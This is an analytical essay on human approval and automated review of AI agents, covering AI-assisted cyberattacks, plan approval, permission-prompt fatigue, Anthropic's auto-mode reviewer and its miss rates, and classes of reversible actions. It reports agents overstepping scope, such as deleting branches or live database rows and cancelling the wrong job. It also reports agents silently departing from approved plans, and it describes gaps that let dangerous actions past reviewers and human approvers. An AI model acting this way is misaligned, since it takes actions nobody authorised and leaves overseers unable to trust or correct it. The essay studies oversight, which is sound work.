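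*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a broader sample but addresses the slightly different question of what attackers used Claude for. It uses the MITRE ATT&CK categories to classify the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop tools, mostly malware, and only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement.

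Many of the 832 may never have got into a network, so these numbers don't show that most attackers keep the delicate work there for themselves. The study also counts uses of Claude rather than approvals, so an operator who confirmed every step would get the same entry as one who left the agent unattended. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that ATT&CK has no category for an agent that carries out an attack without human intervention. GTG-1002 received the highest possible risk score in their study, even though its 30 recorded techniques were comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in how its operators had chained the steps together.

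The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues saw more requests for work inside networks, including from people with modest skills, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. More attackers are probably letting AI act in live operations, but the study can't establish whether those attackers approve its actions.

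### What attackers' choices reveal about human judgement

Attackers who keep an approval that nobody requires of them presumably get something from it. How much they get depends on what they stand to lose. Ignoring the occasional good proposal that a reviewer turns down, a pause pays for itself when

**p × c × L > r**

where p is the chance that the agent is about to do something bad for the operator, c is the share of such mistakes that the reviewer catches, L is what a mistake costs the operator, and r is the cost of the review, including the delay.

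Suppose an agent's report is badly wrong 5% of the time, the reviewer catches half of those errors, and each missed error wastes ten hours of work. A review then saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × 600 minutes = 15 minutes, so a ten-minute review is worthwhile. If a better model is wrong only 2% of the time, the average saving falls to 6 minutes and a sensible operator drops the review, even though the reviewer's judgement is as good as before. So an attacker who drops an approval step hasn't shown that human approval was useless.

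The formula counts harm to victims only when it also hurts the attacker. Attackers may lose nothing if their agent accidentally destroys a hospital's records. In that case L is zero and the formula doesn't justify a review, even if a person would have caught the mistake every time. For a hospital running its own agent, the same mistake would be a catastrophe. An attacker's decision to skip human approval at some step is therefore weak evidence that others can do without it there.

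Some of the decisions attackers keep for themselves set goals rather than check the agent, such as a spy's choice of which ministry to target. People nearly always set the goal, but that doesn't show they are good at noticing when an agent proposes a bad one. The same may be true of decisions about money, which a criminal might keep out of distrust or greed.

Attackers also misjudge their own interests. The hacker in Unit 42's case had removed permission prompts from four AI coding tools, including the hacker's main agent. When asked for a file server, that agent started one in the wrong folder. This exposed access keys, target lists and the agent's own logs to anyone who looked, which is how Unit 42 learned of the operation. The hacker had taken care elsewhere to delete files and disable some logging. A prompt might have prevented the mistake, but only if it had made clear which folder the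 server would expose. The hacker would probably have approved a bare request to start a file server, having asked for one.

The same hacker's autonomous attacks failed, while the manual ones took data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 systems. These results don't show that human judgement made the difference, because the manual attacks used other weaknesses against other products. Unit 42 attributes the agent's failures to how the targets happened to be configured, so a person trying the same break-ins would probably have failed too.

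A person's involvement also doesn't make an attack milder. Anthropic notes that several of the most serious compromises it found came from operations "where a human directed every step". A human decision protects victims only if the person making it wants to protect them, and the people directing these attacks did not.

All of this evidence comes from campaigns that somebody detected, and it's hard to say how that biases it. Autonomous agents may be easier to catch. Otto reports that the tools Google found give up stealth for speed, and Dekel and Fakterman (2026), in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, likewise found that the agents they tracked left distinctive traces. If so, careful groups that keep a person at every important step would be missing from the record. But a group that automates well and finishes within hours may also escape detection. Unit 42's case and exploit_agent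 were both discovered through exposed servers, so the evidence may also overrepresent operators who are careless about supervision.

Each provider also sees only its own part of the activity. The hacker in Unit 42's case had set up models from several companies and used Claude Code only to test connections, in three short sessions. Anthropic could have examined all three without learning how the hacker supervised the attack. A provider can therefore overestimate an agent's autonomy, because its records don't show a person reading the results on another screen and letting the agent continue. It can also underestimate that autonomy when an instruction that looks human came from another company's model.

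The best-supported inference is that companies deploying agents could reasonably copy the GTG-1002 operators' pauses between stages, but mainly to avoid wasted effort. A company that also wants to protect its customers, or strangers whose data its agent can reach, needs someone to refuse harmful actions even when they would suit the company. None of these attackers had any reason to work out where in the process that person should intervene.

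## Approving the target and the plan before work starts

A person can first intervene before the agent starts work, by deciding its goal, which systems it may work on and what means it may use. For example, an office manager might ask an agent to move the staff calendar to a new provider, give it access to the two calendar services but not to email, and tell it to copy entries without deleting the originals.

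If an approver refuses before work starts, there is nothing to undo. Even most of the attackers described above chose their targets, at least roughly. But an approver can refuse only the harm that is visible in the request or the plan, and much of what an agent does depends on what it finds later.

### A request that leaves the scope open

People often set an agent's scope in a single sentence without noticing what they have left out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* includes an example adapted from the company's incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, stored on a programmer's own machine or on a server the whole team uses. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to select some of them and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches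 on their own machine.

The request didn't say where the branches were, how old "old" was or whose work counted. Suppose the user has 10 branches and the server holds 50:

| Reading of the request | Branches deleted | Work lost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own branches, if already merged | 6 | None |
| The user's own branches, if untouched for three months | 7 | One unfinished piece of the user's work |
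| Branches on the server, if untouched for three months | 30 | Unfinished work by several colleagues |

All three readings fit the words. If the agent had asked "Shall I clean up the old branches?", the user would have said yes with their own reading in mind. A list of the 30 branches and their owners would have exposed the misunderstanding, and the agent could have produced one without changing anything. A plan is therefore more useful to an approver if the agent inspects what it will be working on before writing the plan.

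Anthropic tells its automated reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised unless the user has approved it. In another of its examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a group of shared computers and tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had authorised a cancellation but hadn't approved the agent's choice of job. Because agents make such choices constantly, Anthropic exempts file reads and edits inside the project from this test.

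### What the approver of a plan sees and agrees to

Several coding agents have a plan mode for this. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's agent reads files, runs exploratory commands and writes a plan in this mode, and the software normally blocks edits to the user's code until the user approves the plan. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar sequence, which the company recommends for unclear requirements and high-impact changes but not for obvious bug fixes. xAI's agent can also enter plan mode by itself when a task looks ambiguous, but this helps only if the agent notices the ambiguity, and the agent that was deleting branches apparently did not.

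The approver usually sees a plan that lists which files the agent will change and how. The plan may leave out anything the agent doesn't know. For *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed 10 people who work with coding agents. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". An approver who doesn't already know of such a constraint is unlikely to spot the mistake, however carefully they read the plan.

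Approving a plan in Claude Code also determines who approves the later steps, so it can be the last decision a person makes in the task. One option accepts the plan and lets the user review each edit. Another accepts it and hands later approvals to the automated reviewer. If the user started the session with permission checks disabled, the second option turns off further prompts instead, and the block on edits during planning may not apply either.

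### Why users reject more plans than single requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This implies a 97% approval rate for permission requests, slightly above the 93% Anthropic reported earlier.

People probably do engage more with plans, which come up far less often than permission prompts, so cause less fatigue, and describe something the user cares about. But like approval rates, the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how many harmful plans users caught, because users can reject a plan for reasons that have nothing to do with danger. The refusal option in Claude Code is "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted rejections, so the figure could include users who only wanted a different button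 on a web page. The same task can also produce several rejections. A 39% rate means about two rejections for every three approvals, which would happen if users sent many plans back once and eventually accepted all of them.

In an experiment by Felder and colleagues, developers reviewing plans in the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made 54 separate comments or requests. Twelve concerned how the plan was presented, 11 asked for clarification, and 7 corrected or added to what the software should do. This suggests that people find plenty to change even in harmless plans, though the experiment can't show how often they would object to dangerous ones because none of the tasks were dangerous.

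The two percentages also come from different kinds of work. Users tend to ask for plans when a task is large or unclear, while most permission prompts probably concern routine commands. Rejection rates vary between products too. Felder and colleagues cite HULA, a system that requires engineers to approve a plan before it writes code. The engineers approved 82% of the plans.

### Do people notice a bad plan?

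*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 online participants who used a GPT-3.5 agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill, booking flights and setting an alarm. Three of the agent's plans were good and three were flawed. About half the participants could edit the plans, and about half could step in while the agent carried them out.

Most participants trusted the flawed plans. In the groups that couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% did, depending on the task and group. The average distrust rate across those groups was about 13% for both flawed and good plans. If distrust counts as a refusal, d′ is roughly zero, which makes these participants rubber stamps in the strict sense.

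That result needs some qualification, because participants had to judge whether a plan would work, not whether it was dangerous, and the flaws were easy to miss. One plan put two currency transactions into a single step, although the agent could take only one action per step. The experts' ratings were also a poor guide to how well the agent performed. Without human help, it completed one of the flawed plans correctly 78% of the time but succeeded only 6% of the time with a top-rated travel plan, mostly because it chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Reviewing the plan would not have caught that error, because the agent made it while carrying the plan out.

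Editing the plans didn't reliably help. It raised the success rate on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, but it made some good plans worse. When nobody stepped in during execution, the agent set the alarms correctly 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% when participants could edit the plan first. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and current agents write much better plans, though their remaining mistakes may be harder to find.

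Asking reviewers better questions about a plan may help them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans for writing tasks before they judged the resulting drafts. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, a second had to consider how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance on the AI the most, without increasing mental effort. Doing both appeared no better and possibly worse.

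Participants still found the "what if" question more helpful, so a company that designed its approval screen around what users liked might choose the less effective version. The success of the assumptions question fits the interviews in *Waypoint*, where the worst problems came from assumptions in the plan. Whether that question would also help people catch a harmful plan is unknown.

### When the agent departs from the plan

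Approving a plan controls an agent only as far as the agent follows the plan. Felder and colleagues tested this with Waypoint, their tool that shows the agent's assumptions, decisions and planned checks as separate items that a user can comment on and, in some cases, reject. Sixteen developers each planned two new features for a bookmark manager, one with Waypoint and one with an ordinary plan mode. The researchers then had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans without human intervention, and traced 51 commitments the developers had added during review.

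The agents kept 31 of 33 commitments with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan modes. One of the plans accepted in those ordinary modes ended with a check of the finished work against every requirement, which the agent never did. Even with Waypoint, one agent used a method that the accepted plan had explicitly excluded. All 32 results passed the researchers' tests of the requested features, including one where the agent had skipped the planned web and mobile changes. Someone who looked only at the tests would therefore have missed these departures from the plans.

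The comparison is encouraging for Waypoint, but the numbers are small and the two sets of commitments differed. Waypoint also told the agents to record evidence for each check, so the improvement may come more from those instructions than from better reviewing. Review and revision took an average of 18 minutes with Waypoint and 8 with the ordinary modes. Participants were more willing to let the agent proceed with a Waypoint plan, but they did not score significantly better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

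A much larger study, *From Plan to Action* (2026), covered 16,991 runs by coding agents. As Felder and colleagues summarise it, the agents frequently departed from the plans they were given, and a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. An agent should sometimes depart from the plan, such as when it discovers a false assumption, but departures become a problem for control when the approver isn't told about them.

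Developers who approve a plan may not check whether the agent followed it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, and some assumed that the agent had followed its plan and spent less effort reviewing the code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists treating the plan as a "faithful proxy" for the agent's work among the shortcuts that weaken oversight. In the interviews for *Waypoint*, one person barely reviewed the code after reading the plan, while another spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Either approach can work when one person does both reviews, but if a team splits them between people with opposite habits, each may rely on a check that the other isn't doing.

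Felder and colleagues propose requiring fresh approval when the scope, assumptions or evidence behind a plan change. This rule is easiest to enforce when the plan is specific. If the user had approved deleting 30 named branches, software could stop the agent at the 31st, but it couldn't do the same if the user had only approved a "clean up".

### Rules that cover future tasks

Like the permissions described earlier, standing instructions and saved rules approve or refuse many future actions in advance. How long they last depends on where the software stores them. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push" (don't send code to the shared server), the automated reviewer rereads the conversation before each check and blocks the action. But the software shortens long conversations, and Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost if the message containing it is removed. A saved rule that forbids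 pushing applies in every mode.

Many users save rules that allow actions without a prompt, and these rules are often very broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether those two percentages are of all users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly all the people who wrote rules had approved practically everything in advance, and in the second, almost half had. The automatic mode ignores the broadest of these rules.

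*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people without a software background protect themselves better when they set their own permission rules. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. One group reviewed every action, and a second decided only the cases that an automated reviewer referred to them. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

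The rule-setters blocked about 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the people who approved every action, but felt no less in control. Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the random assignment ended, but the gap in blocking rates was slightly larger in the original sample.

Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", which left the decision until the action came up during the day. When asked, the rule-setters approved 67% of the overreaching actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that approved every action individually. The study can't establish why, but setting the rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

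The firm rules, "allow" and "never", blocked 31 of the 46 overreaching actions they decided (67%), while participants blocked only 33% of those they were asked about. However, the "never" rules also blocked 11 actions that the user's tasks required. The people who chose "never" may already have been more cautious, so pushing everyone else towards firm rules might not work as well.

For private information, 23 of the 35 rule-setters chose "ask". "Never" would have stopped every overreaching action without blocking anything useful, but they had no way of knowing that when they chose. Yan suggests that the system propose narrower rules after the user has made some decisions. For example, after a user has approved several messages to the same colleague, it could offer to allow messages to that colleague and keep asking about everyone else.

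## Approving each action as it comes up

A person can veto an agent's individual actions by answering permission prompts as it works. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the coding agent's original default, which required approval for every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Users approve nearly everything, which weakens what is in principle the tightest control a person can have over an agent. When Anthropic showed 1,053 testers a dangerous command, 910 approved it.

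### From the proposed action to the click

Claude Code first checks each action its agent proposes against the user's saved rules, which can allow the action, block it or force a prompt. If no rule applies, the agent can read files without approval, but the software shows the user most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network and waits for a decision before running them. The user can refuse the action, approve it once, or approve it and choose "don't ask again".

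Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes another option on many prompts for shell commands, "Yes, and switch to auto mode". In auto mode, an automated reviewer makes most decisions instead of the user. So a user tired of prompts can approve the current command and avoid many future prompts with the same click.

### How people answer

The approval rate in Claude Code rose from 93% to 97% between Anthropic's two reports. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad actions.

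Many users avoid the prompts altogether. Some save the broad rules described in the previous section, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Some of those sessions presumably ran in isolated containers, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable because the agent can't damage the rest of the computer. Outside such containers, bypassing the prompts leaves almost no actions subject to approval.

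Missing prompts also appear in reports of real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically, and uninformative prompts contributed to 31, so a few reports involved both problems. In most of the 105 cases, the user had no chance to refuse the harmful action, so better wording on the prompt would not have helped.

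People who do see prompts vary in how carefully they say they read them. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These answers are self-reported, and people may not notice their own habits, so the true share of careful readers is probably lower.

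### Approval fatigue before AI agents

Researchers found the same loss of attention to security warnings years before coding agents existed. They call it habituation, a response that weakens with repetition. In one experiment summarised in *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, the time people spent attending to a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures.

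Some of this happens before a person consciously decides anything. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further after that. Warnings that kept changing in appearance held people's attention better.

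Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning out security warnings*, followed people for three weeks and measured whether they heeded permission warnings and how their brains responded. By the end, people heeded the standard warnings much less, while those shown changing warnings remained fairly careful.

Varying the design of agents' approval prompts might also get people to look at each command, but it wouldn't necessarily help them understand what the command will do. Most prompts would still be for harmless actions, so reading them would rarely make a difference.

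### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested permission prompts before making auto mode the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring.

Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The swap changed only the text on the screen, so nothing dangerous ran when a tester approved it.

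The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused 6 that auto mode allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
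| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. Adding the person raises the catch rate by only 0.6 percentage points, or one extra catch in about 176 sessions, even though every session contained a dangerous command.

A second approver is most useful if they catch what the first one misses. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed, rather than 6. The most likely explanation is that the commands that looked less dangerous to people also tended to get past auto mode.

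The testers also got worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's blocking rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, part of the decline reflects which testers got that far.

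Fatigue during the session can't explain most of the failures, however. If everyone had kept up the early catch rate of 17%, the testers would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, preventing only 36 of the 910 dangerous approvals. Perhaps years of using other software had already taught the testers to click through such prompts. Either way, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands if each session had been limited to a handful of prompts.

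### How much the experiment proves

Anthropic was testing its own product, shortly before making it the default for most paying individuals and teams. The sample is large enough that the testers' 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two points. The choice of commands matters more, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it made that choice. If the commands closely resembled the actions its reviewer is told to block, the 89% figure overstates how well the reviewer works. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused.

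A developer whose own database is about to be deleted has a much better reason to read the prompt than the testers, who were paid to complete a coding exercise in a test environment. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the dangerous commands were supposed to be obvious. Even if developers protecting their own systems caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would catch only 41%.

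The software developer Simon Willison found the central claim easy to believe, writing that asking people to click "OK" every few steps would clearly not produce safe behaviour. But he pointed out that auto mode let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's wider safety claims.

Independent researchers have since published two experiments on human approval, and their participants did much better. One is Yan's study of people supervising a simulated assistant, described in the previous section. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports the other, in which 80 unpaid volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Some saw a conventional prompt with a short description, while others saw the user's original restrictions, the relevant history and a statement of what the action would do.

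| Experiment | Harmful requests | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| The same study, with consequences shown | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |

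None of these groups approved requests automatically. The people who saw the consequences refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, but they also told the two apart more accurately. Their d′, the sensitivity measure introduced earlier, works out to about 1.8, compared with 1.3 for the conventional prompt.

The higher catch rates are probably due in large part to how often harmful requests appeared. Someone who sees one every two or three prompts soon starts to expect them, whereas a Claude Code user might go all day without seeing any. The experiments also differed in their participants and in what they counted as harmful. In Yan's study, 88% of the people who were asked to approve each action let the assistant make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because many of them welcomed the call. Only 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

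Better prompts also take longer to read. The median decision took 33 seconds with the consequences shown and 16 seconds with the conventional prompt. At 33 seconds each, 100 prompts would take 55 minutes, so few developers would use this display for every command.

Asking less often may not be enough either. In another of Yan's groups, an automated reviewer allowed eight harmless actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the user's request. Although most of these prompts deserved a refusal, participants blocked only 54% of the overreaching actions, slightly less than the people who reviewed every action. That difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that seeing fewer prompts made participants stricter.

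*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models the problem as allocating limited attention. In its simulations, sending more actions to a person who tires can make outcomes worse, so the safest policy is to ask about only some of them. The result depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and the study had no human participants, but the decline in Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it.

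### How the automated reviewer decides

Anthropic introduced auto mode as an option, then made it the default for new sessions on most paid plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan. Many users therefore now have to opt in to approving each action.

Auto mode still applies the user's narrower saved rules first. It then allows reading and most edits inside the project without a check. It sends almost everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

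The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and a record of the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. It removes the tool results because a web page or file could contain hostile instructions. When Anthropic included both, the reviewer did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had gone too far.

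Without this information, the reviewer can't properly judge some actions. Suppose the agent looks up a list of running jobs and then cancels one by its number. The reviewer sees the number but not the list, so it can't tell whose job it is or whether the agent made the number up. Anthropic has since fixed a few of these gaps. For instance, the software now checks for unsaved work before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the reviewer.

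The review has two stages. In the first, the model is told to block the action if in doubt and gives a one-word answer, which is quick and takes little compute. If it allows the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the model considers the same information again and reasons through the case before it answers.

Anthropic published error rates for an earlier version of the reviewer. On 10,000 real actions by its own employees' agents, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second stage cut this to 0.4%, but it overturned some correct blocks, raising the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%. The last two figures come from only 52 real cases, so the true miss rate for cases of this kind could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

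When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software pauses auto mode and prompts the user. Auto mode resumes if the user approves the action. A user can also go back to a blocked action and approve it by hand. People therefore see far fewer prompts, but many of the remaining ones concern actions that the reviewer flagged as dangerous, and an inattentive user can approve one with a single click.

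Outside firms have tested the reviewer at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic made changes in response, the reviewer's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across all the attacks, including some that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tested whether instructions hidden in web pages and other material could hijack the agent. None of its attacks succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. That is little evidence that the reviewer helped, though, because only about 1 attack in 1,100 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks turned off.

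### What happened in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in ordinary use, where people were working on their own systems. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. An AI model then graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

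Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, meant harm that scored at least 7 out of 10. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity Anthropic tested.

These figures describe only flagged sessions, and Anthropic hasn't published how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto mode sessions, so auto mode would look slightly worse overall. There is no evidence that the flagging was so uneven, but comparing the two modes overall requires assuming that it wasn't.

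Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was still optional in May and June. Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so users who followed its advice would have had more opportunities to cause serious harm in that mode. The manual sessions also do not cleanly test the effect of people reading prompts, because actions that a user's saved rules allowed would have run without a prompt.

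The users in the real sessions had something to lose, which addresses the complaint that Anthropic's testers did not. The experiment avoids the uneven selection of sessions because the testers and auto mode judged the same commands. Since both sources favour auto mode despite their different weaknesses, it probably judges commands better than most people do when they answer prompts. The size of its advantage is much less certain.

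### What the user knows and the reviewer doesn't

The commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous. Many harmful actions are wrong only because they go against something the user meant but didn't write, and automated reviewers do far worse on these. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code deliberately vague tasks and found that auto mode let 81% of the out-of-scope actions through. This was partly because the reviewer never checks edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions that changed something.

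*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the LLM reviewers in three products on the same set of tasks. The reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. For 132 of these 143 actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had looked up. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the reviewers approved only 8% to 26% of the same actions.

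A person could have an advantage here. Someone who asks an agent to clear out old test files knows whether they meant to include their colleagues' files, and might object if they saw a colleague's name in the approval prompt. That requires the prompt to include the name and the user to read it. Neither study tested people on these tasks, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

Sometimes nobody can judge a command from its text alone. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a command that removes old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only files that the computer can recreate. In another, because of a setting in a configuration file, the same command deletes the program's source code and its history. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and gives an automated reviewer a report of what changed. Caper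 then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

The researchers tested Caper on tasks that hid destructive behaviour inside ordinary-looking tools. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. One of the six was Claude Code's auto mode, but the test used an OpenAI model as its reviewer, so the result doesn't measure the product Anthropic sells. A report of a command's effects would probably help human approvers too, since "this will delete your source code" is much harder to misread than the command itself.

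Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. At launch it also said that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who checked every action carefully. But in one experiment, people caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. That result is hard to reconcile with the advice unless people review one important change very differently from 50 routine ones, which seems likely. Users reject plans far more often than single actions, and 76.6% of the practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.

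A careful person could catch many of the dangerous commands that the automated reviewer misses. If someone caught 60% of the 116 that auto mode allowed in the experiment, roughly the rate in Yan's study, the combined catch rate would be about 96% instead of 89.6%. But to find them, the person would have to read every command the reviewer allowed, and would soon be answering prompts all day again.

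It is more practical to decide beforehand which few kinds of action always need a person's approval. Anthropic documents a setting that requires approval for actions such as sending code to a shared server, while the automated reviewer handles the rest. A user who gets three such prompts a day has time to read them. None of these experiments measured how many rare dangerous actions people catch when they get so few prompts.

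## Approving the step from looking to changing

An agent that only looks at a system usually leaves it unchanged. Its mistakes start to do damage when it deletes a file, deploys a new version of a program or gives itself wider access. Escalation means moving from observing a system to changing it, or from lower to higher privileges. A person has time to read only a few approval requests, and escalation is an obvious place for one of them. The GTG-1002 hackers kept a human approval there, before each break-in.

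Companies often think they require approval at this point when they don't. In several well-documented cases, legitimate agents destroyed data or disrupted a live service, and no one is known to have approved that particular action.

### Sorting actions before they reach a person

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Software first checks each proposed action against a list of deny rules and blocks any match. It then checks the remaining actions against a list of allow rules, runs any match without asking, and sends everything else to a person.

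The order in which software checks allow and deny rules matters. Suppose a user has allowed all database commands for convenience but has forbidden deleting the live database. Software that checked the allow rules first would run the deletion.

Huang and Zhou sort actions by how hard they are to undo and how much damage they would do if they were wrong. Some actions are irreversible but do little damage, such as deleting the only copy of a shopping list. Others, such as taking a bank's website offline for an hour, are expensive even though they are easy to reverse.

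For reversibility, Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Example | Suggested rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Reading a file | Act freely |
| Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| Compensable | Creating a database table, which may leave a small trace when removed | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
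| Hard to recover | Changing who has access to a system | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Sending a confidential document to an outsider | Never act without explicit authorisation |

They call a change "restorable" only if someone recorded the earlier state in full, the user has the authority to put it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An undo command doesn't guarantee any of this. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a saved copy of a file that another person had edited in the meantime, they erased that person's work in all eight trials. A more careful method kept the other person's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but had to leave the file unchanged when they were on the same line.

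In their draft ratings of 536 tools, 203 could change something, and 115 of those were irreversible in their broadest use. Sufi later reviewed 148 of these ratings with an AI's suggestions but agreed with only 75, rating 67 of the others as harder to undo. Part of the disagreement was about whether to count everyone who might notice a change. Two companies could therefore adopt the same five classes and still require approval for quite different actions.

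*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) grades actions by both how reversible and how consequential they are. Its twelve classes range from reading records, through payments and regulatory filings, to creating more agents or giving them credentials. It calls the last class "amplifying" because one decision can lead to many actions.

### One request, worked through the rules

An online shop might ask its agent to free up space on a server. It might let the agent read anything and delete files that the server can recreate, but forbid it to switch off logging, change its own permissions or delete the customer database.

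| Proposed action | Deny rules | Allow rules | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the largest folders | No match | Match | Runs |
| Delete cached thumbnails | No match | Match | Runs |
| Switch off logging to save space | Match | Not checked | Blocked |
| Make itself an administrator | Match | Not checked | Blocked |
| Delete a 400-gigabyte disk called "staging-old" | No match | No match | Goes to a person |

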